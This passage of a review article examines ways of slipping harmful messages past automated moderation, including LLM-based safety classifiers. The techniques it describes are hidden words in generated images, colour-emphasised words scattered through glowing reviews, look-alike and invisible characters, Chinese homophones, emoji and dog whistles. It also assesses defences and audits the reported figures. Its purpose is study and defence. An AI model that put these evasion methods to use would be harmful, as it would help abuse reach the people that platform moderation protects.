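According to the abstract, people recognise such content easily, with over 95.75 percent accuracy. That figure comes from four people who each examined 300 posts. They knew that each picture contained a hidden word and had been told to look for it carefully.

In a separate study, 114 people judged whether posts were harmful, without knowing that the pictures might contain hidden words. Each judged six posts, two of each kind.

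| Kind of word | Informed: found the word (%) | Uninformed, on phones: judged the post harmful (%) | Uninformed, on desktops: judged the post harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-formed | 97.00 | 70.45 | 67.86 |
| Compositional | 95.75 | 71.43 | 64.39 |
| Brightness | 98.25 | 89.29 | 68.18 |

People can read these words when they search for them, but uninformed people missed the harm in between 11 and 36 percent of their judgements, depending on the kind of word and the device. The two studies also measured different things. An uninformed person who called a post harmless may have overlooked the word, or may have read it and found the sentence too odd to be a threat, while someone who called it harmful may have guessed from the unfinished sentence.

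All six posts were harmful, and random guessing would have scored 50 percent on average, so 64 percent is weak evidence that people noticed anything. The participants were also looking for harm, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't. Anyone who found a word in the first picture could then look for one in the next.

The percentages don't fit the group sizes either. The paper reports 17 desktop users and 97 phone users. If 17 people judge two posts each, they give 34 answers, and no whole number of answers out of 34 equals 67.86 percent. All six percentages would fit groups of 28 and 66 people, but only if the phone and desktop columns are swapped in the object-formed row. In that case, phone users did better on two kinds of post and worse on the third, and the researchers' conclusion that phones consistently help would be wrong.

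How people compare with models depends on which study is used. For reading, the models should be compared with the informed viewers, because the models were also told that the image contained text, possibly harmful. Informed viewers scored 96 percent on compositional words, while the models scored at most 2 percent. For judging object-formed posts, there may be no gap. The uninformed participants flagged 68 to 70 percent, about the same as ChatGPT-4o and less than Grok 4 or Gemma-3-27B, although the people and the models did not judge the same set of posts.

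Followers who know the trick will find nearly every word, so an attacker can use the disguise to spread a message within a group. Strangers may miss the words, and so may human reviewers who don't know to look for them. Reviewing such posts by hand would help more if the reviewers had been warned.

### Retraining only the vision encoder

To repair the models, Li, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 posts of each kind. They updated only the vision encoder and left the language model's parameters unchanged, so any improvement in reading had to come from changes in the encoder's output.

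| Model and kind of word | Read, before → after (%) | Flagged, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, object-formed | 70.44 → 97.75 | 76.61 → 96.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, brightness | 4.88 → 76.40 | 35.22 → 86.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compositional | 0.51 → 89.33 | 30.85 → 87.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, object-formed | 54.12 → 82.42 | 51.03 → 65.93 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, brightness | 4.64 → 58.24 | 34.02 → 56.04 |
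| LLaVA-1.5-7B, compositional | 2.06 → 68.13 | 27.32 → 56.04 |

The share of words that the two models could read rose by an average of 55.94 percentage points. (The abstract gives this figure as the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, but that model's average gain was 62.6 points.) Reading improved much more clearly than it did after fine-tuning on SmuggleBench, where Li and colleagues found that the model flagged many more images but read only a few more.

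After training, both models came close to their results on plain text. LLaVA-1.5-7B had flagged only 62.4 percent of the posts in plain text, so a better encoder would probably not raise its score much above 56 to 66 percent. A platform that used LLaVA would also need a better language model.

It is unclear how far the improvement extends. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 389 posts before training and 178 after it for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 194 and 91 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers probably removed the training posts from the test, as they should. But like Qu and colleagues, they don't report excluding the test's hidden words from the training set. The unfinished sentence also narrows down what the hidden word could be. A model that had learned to recognise a few dozen likely words from vague outlines might do well on this test and badly on a web address.

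### Is the encoder the bottleneck?

Li, Zhou and colleagues don't report what happens when only the language model is trained, and without that comparison their result could just mean that training on these posts helps. The idea of freezing the language model comes from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who describe a fuller experiment in *Position*. They trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested each version on 150 pictures whose details merge into words when the picture is small:

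| Part trained | Words read at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 |
| Adapter only | 0 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 |
| Vision encoder and adapter | 82.0 |
| Whole model | 90.0 |

The adapter is a small component that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The version in which only the language model was retrained read 2.7 percent of the words, even with 32 attempts per picture.

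Gao and colleagues use these results to argue that models should do part of their reasoning on the image itself, before they convert it into a form suited to language. They divide the loss of visual information into two parts:

total loss ≤ encoder loss + projection loss

Encoder loss is information the task requires but the encoder fails to capture. Projection loss is information that disappears when the adapter converts the encoder's output. Their theory puts most weight on projection loss, which they argue later reasoning cannot undo. But the version with a retrained encoder read 86.7 percent of the words through the original adapter, so the adapter could carry the necessary information once the encoder supplied it. This suggests that the failure to read hidden words comes from encoder loss.

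It also gives a reason to doubt that such training fixes the problem in general. The gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the encoders memorised patterns specific to each task. Peng and colleagues had more success training a model to transcribe hidden text, and that model also improved on other groups' pictures. CamHarmTI's retrained models have not had a comparable test on other groups' images.

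### The early layers

A vision encoder is a stack of layers, each of which updates the representation of every part of the image and passes it to the next. Li, Zhou and colleagues divided the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into early, middle and late layers, then trained one group at a time and kept the rest of the model frozen.

For compositional and brightness-modulated words, training the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training the middle or late layers. For object-formed words, the choice of layers made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same pattern.

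This makes sense if the original early layers keep fine local detail but discard the broad differences in light and shade that form the letters, because the later layers then can't recover the letters. Words made of shells have clear outlines, which the early layers keep anyway. Heatmaps of the parts of the picture that influenced the output fit this explanation, because after training the early layers responded to much larger areas.

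The experiment shows that retraining the early layers is nearly enough, so the repair would take less compute. It does not prove that the fault lies in those layers, because a change there alters the input to every later layer and so has more opportunity to affect the result than a change near the end.

### Examples in the prompt, and other abilities

Li, Zhou and colleagues also tried putting three solved examples in the prompt, a remedy that needs no training. With the examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 0.57 percent of the compositional words, compared with 0.56 percent without them, or two posts both times. The share of compositional posts it flagged fell from 11.30 to 2.56 percent, so the examples seem mainly to have made it less likely to flag posts it couldn't read.

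The other two models in this test, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Gemma-3-27B, have exactly the same six scores with the examples as without them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's percentages fit 354 posts without examples and 351 with them, which is consistent with the researchers removing the three examples from the test. Removing three posts would have changed the other two models' percentages at least slightly, so their scores with examples are probably copied from the baseline.

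The conclusion still seems right, because Gao and colleagues found the same thing independently. Given three examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 still read none of Gao and colleagues' hidden words on the first attempt. The language model can learn the task from an example, but the example doesn't change how the encoder processes the next picture. Shrinking the picture does change what the encoder receives, and it helped with both compositional and brightness-modulated words.

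Retraining an encoder could damage a model's other abilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues checked for this with MM-Vet, a general test of visual tasks, and found the scores of both retrained models largely unchanged. They report no separate test on documents, where Peng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on hidden text seriously damaged performance.

### No harmless posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues report no test on harmless posts, with or without hidden words. Their closest test used the typed, unfinished sentences, which had no pictures. CamHarmTI therefore gives no false positive rate or balanced accuracy for any model, before or after training.

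This matters most for the retrained models. Every post they trained on was harmful, so the training would not have discouraged them from flagging any picture with a hidden word. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have learned to do this to some extent. After training, it flagged 86.52 percent of the brightness-modulated posts but read the word in only 76.40 percent, so it flagged at least 10 percent without reading the word. LLaVA-1.5-7B still failed to flag 44 percent of them, so it had not learned to flag everything in that style.

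People often spell harmless words with objects, such as a couple's names in shells on a beach. A retrained model that flags 97 percent of the harmful object-formed posts might also flag many of these. For compositional posts, the harmless words that Pu and colleagues hid in scenes would be a good first test for such false flags.

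## Text whose layout carries the message

Even when a post has no picture, a reader sees a page with fonts, colours and line breaks, while a text classifier receives a string of characters.

Google's Perspective API scores how toxic a comment is. Its client code defines a comment as a single string, which the service treats as plain text unless the platform labels it as HTML. The platform can also send the article under discussion or earlier messages, but a text entry has no field for font, colour or position on the screen.

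A language model divides text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and processes them in order. Suppose a user of the platform that bans picnics posts a glowing 100-word hotel review in which "lunch", "on", "the" and "grass" appear far apart, in red. A reader may notice the four red words immediately. If the platform sends only plain text to the classifier, the colour is lost, and the classifier receives a positive hotel review that mentions lunch and grass.

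### Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters

Older attacks changed the characters themselves. People write "!d10t" for "idiot", which readers have little trouble understanding. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) found that such visual changes reduced the performance of language software by up to 82 percent. Their defenses helped but did not fully restore performance. *Perturbations in the Wild* used misspellings taken from people's own writing, and reports that they fooled two language models often used as classifiers, BERT about 83 percent of the time and RoBERTa about 91 percent.

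Look-alike letters are harder to spot. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code, so a common word containing it breaks into rare or unknown tokens. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect on a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text, which is a different task from moderation. The share of texts that evaded the detector was 13 percent with 5 percent of the characters swapped and 41 percent with 20 percent swapped. Swapping more characters did not increase it further.

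Many automated attacks of this kind ruin the message. *TaeBench* examined 940,000 texts from more than 20 attack methods and kept 264,000 that fooled a classifier while remaining natural and recognisably toxic. Those texts still evaded current moderation models and services.

Current language models handle such text better, but not perfectly. *SinoGlyphBench* altered Chinese characters by splitting them into their components or borrowing similar shapes from other scripts. Two annotators recovered the original character in 99 percent of their answers. Across 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the alterations raised the share of harmful items missed by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7 points. The models seem to have become less reliable, not just more lenient.

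### Rendering the text and reading it back

All of these attacks exploit the fact that many different strings can look the same on a screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, even includes a space of zero width, which changes the string but usually not its appearance. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes a simple defence:

1. Software draws the text as an image, as a browser would.
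2. OCR converts the image back into characters.
3. The classifier judges the new string.

The invisible characters disappear in the first step, and OCR will usually read a Cyrillic "а" among Latin letters as a Latin one. Some models skip OCR and work on the image directly. Both versions can be attacked, as the paper's subtitle, *Text Attacks Against ViT and OCR*, shows. A ViT, or vision transformer, is a common type of vision encoder.

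Rendering text as an image can also reduce a model's accuracy. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on a general knowledge test fell from 76.0 to 68.5 percent when the questions were presented as images. *SinoGlyphBench* tested its altered characters both as text and as images, and it doesn't treat rendering as a universal fix, because an image preserves the characters' shapes but adds a chance of misreading them.

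Rendering the hotel review and then running OCR would not help with the red words, because ordinary OCR returns a string without colours. The classifier would receive the same 100 words as before.

### Harmful words that stand out in a harmless review

Yang and colleagues presented the main study of this kind of attack at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took harmful sentences of at most ten words and mixed the words into top-rated reviews of hotels, films, restaurants and products. They created 108 layouts by varying whether the words stayed whole, where they appeared, and how they differed visually from the rest of the text.

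The researchers chose among the layouts in two rounds of surveys with 370 participants. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of texts containing the same harmful sentence and picked the text where the sentence was easier to recognise. The best 21 layouts went on to the second round, where 250 people read one text in each layout on their phones and typed out any harmful words they found. The researchers checked these answers by hand. Recognition ranged from 72 to 92 percent and averaged 80 percent. Ten layouts reached the required 80 percent.

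The study covers thirteen moderation systems and reports single-attempt results for ten of them, using the layout that 92 percent of participants recognised. Eight of the ten detected less than 6 percent of the texts in every category of harm. Azure AI Content Safety detected 12 to 17 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected 7 to 12 percent.

This table converts the results to evasion rates, in percent, and adds three older attacks that Yang and colleagues ran on the same systems: DeepWordBug, TextBugger and a version of TextFooler that used look-alike letters.

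| System | Unaltered text | Older attacks | Layout attack, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45.8 | 37.8 to 38.2 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 to 23.3 | 100 |
| Enkrypt AI | 25.0 | 24.9 to 26.9 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.3 | 18.9 to 21.7 | 98.5 to 100 |
| OpenAI Omni | 11.8 | 18.5 to 19.3 | 97.1 to 100 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 11.0 | 16.9 to 18.1 | 95.5 to 100 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 7.6 to 10.0 | 95.6 to 97.7 |
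| Perspective API | 28.0 | 32.4 to 32.8 | 94.1 to 99.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 | 5.2 to 7.6 | 88.2 to 93.2 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 23.3 | 32.9 to 33.7 | 83.3 to 88.4 |

The paper gives the rates for unaltered text by category, and the first column combines them. Some sentences belong to several categories and so count more than once, which may be why ShieldGemma appears to do better under attack than without it.

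On the other three systems, the older attacks evaded detection between 8.4 percent of the time (Amazon Nova Lite) and 62.6 percent (the smaller ShieldGemma). Where these rates can be compared with the first column, the older attacks raised evasion by about 10 points at most, and most of the sentences that got through would have got through anyway. That would explain why three different methods had almost the same success on each system.

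The older attacks may have been weak in this test. *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) used character swaps as a baseline and measured an evasion rate of 41 percent for GPT-4o, four times the highest rate in the table. The comparison with the layout attack is also uneven, because only the layout attack came with a long, friendly review.

### How much of this is dilution?

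The texts contained more than 20 times as much harmless as harmful material. A classifier that gives one score to a whole text may pass a threat because most of the text is pleasant. Yang and colleagues tested this on Perspective API. The evasion rate was 70 percent when they mixed the harmful words into a review without visual emphasis, and 99 percent when they added the emphasis.

Since Perspective API missed about 28 percent of the unaltered sentences, mixing accounts for roughly 42 percentage points of the increase and emphasis for 29. Most of the effect on this system therefore did not depend on visual styling.

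Even the 70 percent reflects more than dilution, because scattering a sentence through a review separates its words as well as surrounding them with praise. Yang and colleagues report no test in which the harmful sentence stayed in one piece inside the review. The difference matters for defence. A platform can counter simple dilution by scoring each sentence separately, and Perspective API's output format has a place for scores of individual passages. But scoring each sentence won't help much if the harmful words are scattered over ten sentences.

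Another experiment makes the role of dilution less clear. The researchers shortened the reviews to vary the ratio of harmless to harmful text, and evasion stayed above 94 percent on Perspective API and above 91 percent on Azure at every ratio. This suggests that the amount of harmless text hardly matters once the words are styled. But the ratios run from 0.01 to 0.9, and the paper doesn't explain what they measure. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.01 would mean there was almost no harmless text.

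### How did the styling reach a text classifier?

Yang and colleagues never explain how bold type, colour or highlighting reached systems that accept only text. This is a serious gap. If they had sent plain text, the versions with and without colour would have been the same string, and Perspective API would have given both the same score. The extra 29 points must come from a difference in the string itself. There are at least three candidates:

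- The string included markup, such as HTML tags around the harmful words. The tags would put still more characters between those words.
- The researchers replaced ordinary letters with special Unicode characters that look bold. That would make the attack partly a look-alike attack, though it can't produce colour or highlighting.
- The two versions also differed in some other way, such as the position of the words.

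In each case the styling helps people find the message, but something else causes the classifier to miss it. How well the attack works on a real platform would then depend on what the platform sends to its classifier, which may differ from what the researchers sent. There is little time left to test this on Perspective API, which will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Developers have also replaced many of the other systems, including GPT-4o and both Gemini models.

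### What the participants knew

The participants knew the survey contained harmful language and that their task was to find it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made participants more vigilant than ordinary readers.

To test whether the warning itself made people see harm in harmless texts, the researchers ran two more surveys with the same warning but no harmful texts. In one, 122 people wrongly called a text harmful in 2.74 percent of 2,440 judgements. In the other, 125 people did so in 3.40 percent of 2,500. These low error rates, together with the requirement to type out the words, are good evidence that the recognition rates don't come from guessing.

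It is not evidence about people who weren't warned, and in the CamHarmTI study such people often missed the harm. Words in a contrasting style are probably easier to notice than words made of beach mats, since the styling is meant to attract attention, but nobody has measured this for casual readers.

Each layout seems to have appeared in one text per topic, so the 92 percent figure also rests on just five texts and about 250 answers. The researchers evidently tested the moderation systems on a larger set of texts in the same layout, and they assumed that people would recognise those messages equally well.

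### A reading failure with every character present

If a platform removes the colour before classification, a transcript of the hotel review would still be perfect, but the system can't recover the message because only the colour marked "lunch", "on", "the" and "grass" as belonging together. This is a reading failure because the information is lost before the system starts to interpret anything, even though the transcript has none of the errors that usually indicate one. An extraction rate that only checks whether the harmful words occur somewhere in the transcript would count the message as read.

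The picnic poem differs because its line breaks are characters, so a model that receives the poem also receives all the information needed to find the message. One could tell the two failures apart by giving a person the exact string that the classifier received, with no styling. If the person can work out the message, the classifier had enough information and failed to interpret it.

Yang and colleagues didn't run such a test or ask the language models to repeat the hidden sentence, so their results may mix failures to read with failures to understand. If the strings contained HTML tags, the classifier did receive the arrangement in coded form, and some of the misses were failures to understand. Some misses on the texts without emphasis may also be failures to understand, because a patient person might still pick out a threat scattered through a restaurant review.

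### Defences that nobody measured

Yang and colleagues discuss defences in an appendix but test none of them. They think fine-tuning older classifiers on examples of the attack could help, but that prompts warning a model about the attack would not generalise. They argue that a robust detector needs built-in rules for the possible transformations, which a customer of a commercial service can't add. They did try other decision thresholds on Perspective API and Azure, but this helped little and reduced accuracy on a balanced set of harmful and harmless texts.

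Four older classifiers based on BERT and related models detected 15 to 20 percent of the texts after one attempt, more than nearly all of the newer systems, although they had caught only 60 to 69 percent of the unaltered sentences. Older designs might be less affected by layout, or these four might flag more text of every kind. The paper gives no false positive rate for harmless reviews with emphasised words, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

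Some evidence on fine-tuning comes from character art, a related attack in which many small characters form large letters. In tests by Berezin and colleagues, it evaded ten language models and three dedicated toxicity detectors every time. Fine-tuning reduced the evasion rate against LLaMA 3.1 70B from 100 to 18 percent. The fine-tuned model handled new fonts but had trouble with new phrases, and when ordinary prose filled the large letters, the evasion rate was still 96 percent. A model fine-tuned on existing layouts could well have the same trouble with new ones.

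Some platforms remove styling before they classify a post. Yang and colleagues point out that capital letters survive this, and that about 80 percent of participants recognised messages marked with capitals. A more basic problem is that readers still see the styling removed from the classifier's copy, and the attack exploits this difference. A platform could instead remove colour and highlighting from the published post, so that readers and software get the same text, but users who had innocent reasons for the styling would lose it too.

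A moderation system could instead keep the markup and use it to collect all the words in a post that share an unusual style, then classify them as a separate text. For the hotel review, that text would be "lunch on the grass". This needs no vision model, and words emphasized for innocent reasons would usually still be harmless when extracted. The method would fail if each word had a different style, or if the message depended on position alone.

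### Would a picture of the page help?

A vision-language model given a screenshot at least receives the colours. Yang and colleagues didn't test screenshots, even though GPT-4o and the Gemini models accept images. Studies of related tasks give reasons to doubt that a model would understand the message from a screenshot.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) found that vision-language models read printed words almost perfectly but often can't tell what font they are in, how large they are or whether they are bold. Larger models were not consistently better, and the paper attributes the problem to training data that rarely describes typography. If that is right, further training could fix it.

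Colour does affect the models, but not always usefully. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), recolouring a few emotional words in an image of a text changed the sentiment the models assigned to the text. The paper recommends standardising the appearance of text before giving it to a model. That would protect against this bias, but it would also remove the red from the hotel review.

Character art gives the most direct evidence on screenshots of text. Berezin and colleagues gave models screenshots of large letters filled with ordinary prose, and the models processed only the prose. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (Hua and West, 2026) tested eight newer vision-language models on images of harmful words drawn in eight kinds of character. A word counted as detected if the model described the image's emotion as negative. At full size, Gemini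 3 Flash detected 60 percent of the English words drawn in solid blocks and none of those drawn with cheerful English words. Across all models, sizes and both languages in the study, the detection rates were 45 percent for solid blocks and 6 percent for cheerful English words.

This measure is indirect, since a model might read a word and still call the image neutral. Every image contained a harmful word, so the study gives no false positive rate.

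Shrinking the images generally improved detection, as it did for words hidden in generated scenes. It would hinder detection in the hotel review, where the harmful words are in ordinary print and would become illegible. Berezin and colleagues add that a system that reads only the large letters would miss a threat in the small ones, so a moderator that works from screenshots would need to examine the page at more than one size.

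Emphasised words should be easier for a vision-language model to read than character art, because each word is legible. The model would only have to identify the words that share a style and read them together. Testing this would require little more than screenshots of the texts Yang and colleagues have released, plus harmless reviews with a few words in red to measure false positives.

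## Coded words: homophones, emoji and dog whistles

On the platform that bans picnics, a user could write "pick Nick at noon", post a basket emoji next to a clock, or ask who is coming to "the committee". The moderation system receives every character and no styling is lost, but the characters alone don't show how the words sound, what the basket stands for, or what a group of friends has agreed to call a picnic. If the system takes these posts literally and allows them, that is the clearest form of interpretation failure.

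A newcomer can work out what "pick Nick" and the basket mean. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes such writing as an attempt to exclude machines but not people, since its writers want a broad audience to understand them. "The committee" excludes people too, as does a dog whistle, which has an innocent meaning for most people and another, often hostile, for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". A speaker who is challenged can always claim the innocent meaning.

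Some codes fall in between. White supremacists use "did you see Kyle?" because "see Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil". Anyone could hear the resemblance if they listened for it, but few people would.

### Emoji in place of words

For *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote 3,930 short English statements to test how well software detects hate expressed with emoji. Many of the statements differ from one another by only a word or an emoji. Perspective API caught 98 percent of one set of hateful statements when they named the targeted group in words, but 14 percent when an emoji stood for the group. When emoji replaced both the group and the threat or insult, it caught none, compared with 97 percent of the versions in words.

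Perspective API flagged 94 percent of statements in which an emoji replaced only the threatening verb, but it still flagged 80 percent when the threatening emoji was swapped for a friendly one. It was evidently reacting to the name of the group and ignoring the emoji, which testing without the harmless versions would not have revealed.

### Chinese homophones

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation or differ only in tone, so codes based on sound are easy to invent. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example, in which people write *là jī*, "spicy chicken", when they mean *lā jī*, "rubbish".

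*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of large language models on such codes. It contains 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, in which software replaced about 30 percent of the characters with homophones or emoji. GPT-4o's macro F1 score fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 with homophones and 0.754 with emoji. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for offensive sentences and one for harmless ones. The first combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of offensive sentences caught, and the second is calculated the same way for harmless sentences. The drop could therefore mean that the model missed more offensive sentences, flagged more harmless ones, or both.

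Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, reported the share of toxic sentences caught separately. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied layout.) They altered 2,533 toxic sentences in eight ways, dropped versions that human readers found hard to understand, and tested nine models. This table gives the percentage of toxic sentences that five of the models caught, with instructions in Chinese:

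| Model | Plain | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 48.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 49.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 44.2 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 39.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 68.1 | 90.2 |
| **Average of all nine** | 86.2 | 51.3 | 73.6 |

The average evasion rate rose from 14 percent to 49 percent with homophones and to 26 percent with emoji. Emoji had little effect on Qwen-turbo, which suggests that they are not inherently hard to decode.

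People are more inventive than software that picks substitutes from a dictionary. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote, all of which replace words with others that sound similar. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly wordplay or typing errors, so the false positive rate measures how often a model mistakes harmless substitutions for offensive ones. The best model, o3-mini, missed 46 percent of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 56 percent and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent. Like SmuggleBench, the test has no plain-text control.

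Newer models still have trouble with disguised Chinese. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from real posts that had escaped moderation until users reported them, and used software to reword them repeatedly in response to each model's verdicts. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ended up letting through about 73 percent of the posts. The rewordings mix homophones with split characters, metaphors and slang, so this rate is not for homophones alone. The test includes no harmless posts, so it can't measure how often the models wrongly flag them.

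### Converting words to sounds

If a post disguises a word by changing its spelling, a system can try to recover the word from its pronunciation. For Mandarin, software converts the post to pinyin, the standard way of writing the language in Latin letters, leaves out the tone marks, and gives the model both versions. The model then receives "spicy chicken" together with "la ji", which is also how "garbage" is written in pinyin without tone marks.

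With pinyin, GPT-4o's score on homophones rose slightly in Xiao and colleagues' tests, from 0.727 to 0.741, although they concluded that pinyin made every model worse. Its score on the unaltered sentences fell from 0.796 to 0.763. When Guo and colleagues retested the method on real comments, GPT-4o missed 125 of the 250 offensive comments instead of 141, but wrongly flagged 9 harmless ones instead of 6. On a platform where almost all comments are harmless, the extra false positives could outweigh the benefit of catching more offensive comments.

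There is reason to expect only a modest gain from converting text to pinyin, because "la ji" is the pronunciation of both the insult and the dish. The conversion exposes the code but also makes an ordinary menu look suspicious, and the model still has to distinguish the two meanings. Pinyin also gives different spellings to some words that speakers of some dialects pronounce alike, such as *shān* ("mountain") and *sān* ("three"). It can't help with codes that aren't based on sound.

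### Replacing known codes from a dictionary

Ma and colleagues combined sound with a dictionary of toxic words and a check on context. Their software works in three steps:

1. It links characters that share a pronunciation, ignoring tone, and adds links for common dialect confusions such as *sh* and *s*.
2. It compares every short string of characters in the post with the dictionary and lists each string that could be a toxic word in disguise.
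3. A language model calculates how probable the sentence is as written and with the toxic word put back. The software makes the replacement with the largest difference in favour of the toxic word, then repeats the calculation until no replacement makes the sentence more probable.

The comparison uses

difference = log P(sentence as written) − log P(sentence with the toxic word)

and a negative result means that the toxic version is more likely. Suppose the model gives "this phone is spicy chicken" a log probability of −30 and "this phone is rubbish" −22. The difference is −8, so the software restores "rubbish". For "we ordered spicy chicken", the values might be −20 and −29. The difference is then +9, and the dish stays on the menu.

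The last step, the context check, is essential. Without it, the software turned *gān jìng* ("clean") into *gàng jīng* ("troll"), since the two differ only in tone and in a final *n* or *ng* that many speakers merge. On the ToxiCloakCN homophones, only 9.7 percent of the characters it marked as disguised were correct replacements. The context check raised this to 90.4 percent but lowered the share of disguised characters restored correctly from 78 to 64 percent.

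The method needs no training, and a moderator can see which word it restored. But it restores only words in its dictionary, so it can't discover new slang, and it doesn't handle emoji. Ma and colleagues also evaluated the restored text, not the moderation decisions that would follow. A classifier still has to judge that text, since a sentence like "This phone is rubbish" breaks few platforms' rules.

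### Glossaries of dog whistles

A moderation system needs information about what a dog whistle means, because correcting the spelling won't reveal it. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, with an explanation and at least one real example for each. To test whether such terms evade detection, they filled the gap in 237 hateful sentence templates with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API gave the versions with dog whistles much lower toxicity scores on average.

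This shows that Perspective API didn't apply the hidden meaning, but it isn't clear that it should have. A sentence expressing hatred of "cosmopolitans" might really be about people who travel a lot. Most terms in the glossary have innocent meanings that may be more common than the coded one. For example, the glossary includes "bankers", and a rule that flagged every post containing that word would mostly catch news about banks.

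Suppose 10,000 posts a day contain "committee", the picnickers' code word, and 100 of them are about picnics. A rule that flags the word catches all 100, but it also flags 9,900 posts about school boards and parliaments, so 99 percent of the posts it flags are false positives.

A better glossary can help a model choose between meanings. *Explain the Flag* (2026) presents vocabularies that record what each term means in harmless and contentious contexts, and which characteristic it targets, such as religion. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) uses a language model to decide whether a term has its coded or ordinary sense.

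Glossaries also go out of date, because insiders drop a term once outsiders recognise it. After a 1988 campaign advertisement, the name of Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder, worked as a racist dog whistle in American politics. Commentators soon denounced the advertisement as racist, and within a few years the members of Congress who mentioned Horton were on average much more liberal. Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle. A glossary that still listed it as one would flag the wrong speakers. Finding new terms is harder, because the people who know them have no reason to share them. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group language, describes an earlier method that looks for candidate terms in the social and temporal patterns of online conversations, which could help keep a glossary current.

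### The surrounding conversation

People and software often use the surrounding words to work out what a term means, but a model can rely on them too heavily. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), GPT-4 called "Mohammedan" outdated and possibly disrespectful in one post, but hostile to Muslims in another that also contained the word "wretches". It did not recognize "Abdul" as a slur, probably because it took the word for the name of the person addressed. Context therefore helped with posts that were already openly abusive, which a moderation system needs the least help to identify.

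Earlier messages might have shown that nobody in the conversation was called Abdul. Most of the benchmarks can't measure how much earlier messages would help, because they consist of single sentences or comments. Guo and colleagues removed comments that were unclear without their context, which makes the labels more reliable but excludes the comments for which context would matter most.

### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

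Kirk and colleagues found that existing software ignored emoji. They then asked trained annotators to write statements that a classifier would get wrong, and fine-tuned the classifier on those statements. The annotators also wrote a nearly identical version of each statement with the opposite label, so the classifier couldn't succeed by treating a certain emoji as always hateful. One round, with about 2,000 examples, raised accuracy from 33 to 83 percent on hateful statements in which an emoji stood for the targeted group, and hardly affected performance on ordinary text. Two further rounds improved the classifier little.

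However, the fine-tuned classifier flagged 55 percent of harmless sentences that mention a group and contain no emoji, such as "My new manager is a woman". A platform that used it would block harmless posts by some of the people it was meant to protect.

Yang, Cui and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on far less data, as few as ten examples, and compared this with putting examples in the prompt. Besides emoji, they tested words shortened to the first letters of their pinyin. All figures are percentages of sentences.

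| GPT-4o-mini | Initials caught | Emoji caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Ten examples of each code in the prompt | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |

The fine-tuned model flagged almost a third of harmless sentences, which makes it useless as a moderator. In one post, the writer used emoji to admire someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break. The model classified the joke about the leg as an insult.

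Putting examples in the prompt looks like a much better defence, but the harmless sentences in this test were ordinary ones, so the 4 percent figure doesn't show how a model handles harmless abbreviations. "SR" can stand for *shā rén*, "to kill someone", or *shēng rì*, "birthday". A model that has learned to associate initials with harmful content might flag birthday wishes.

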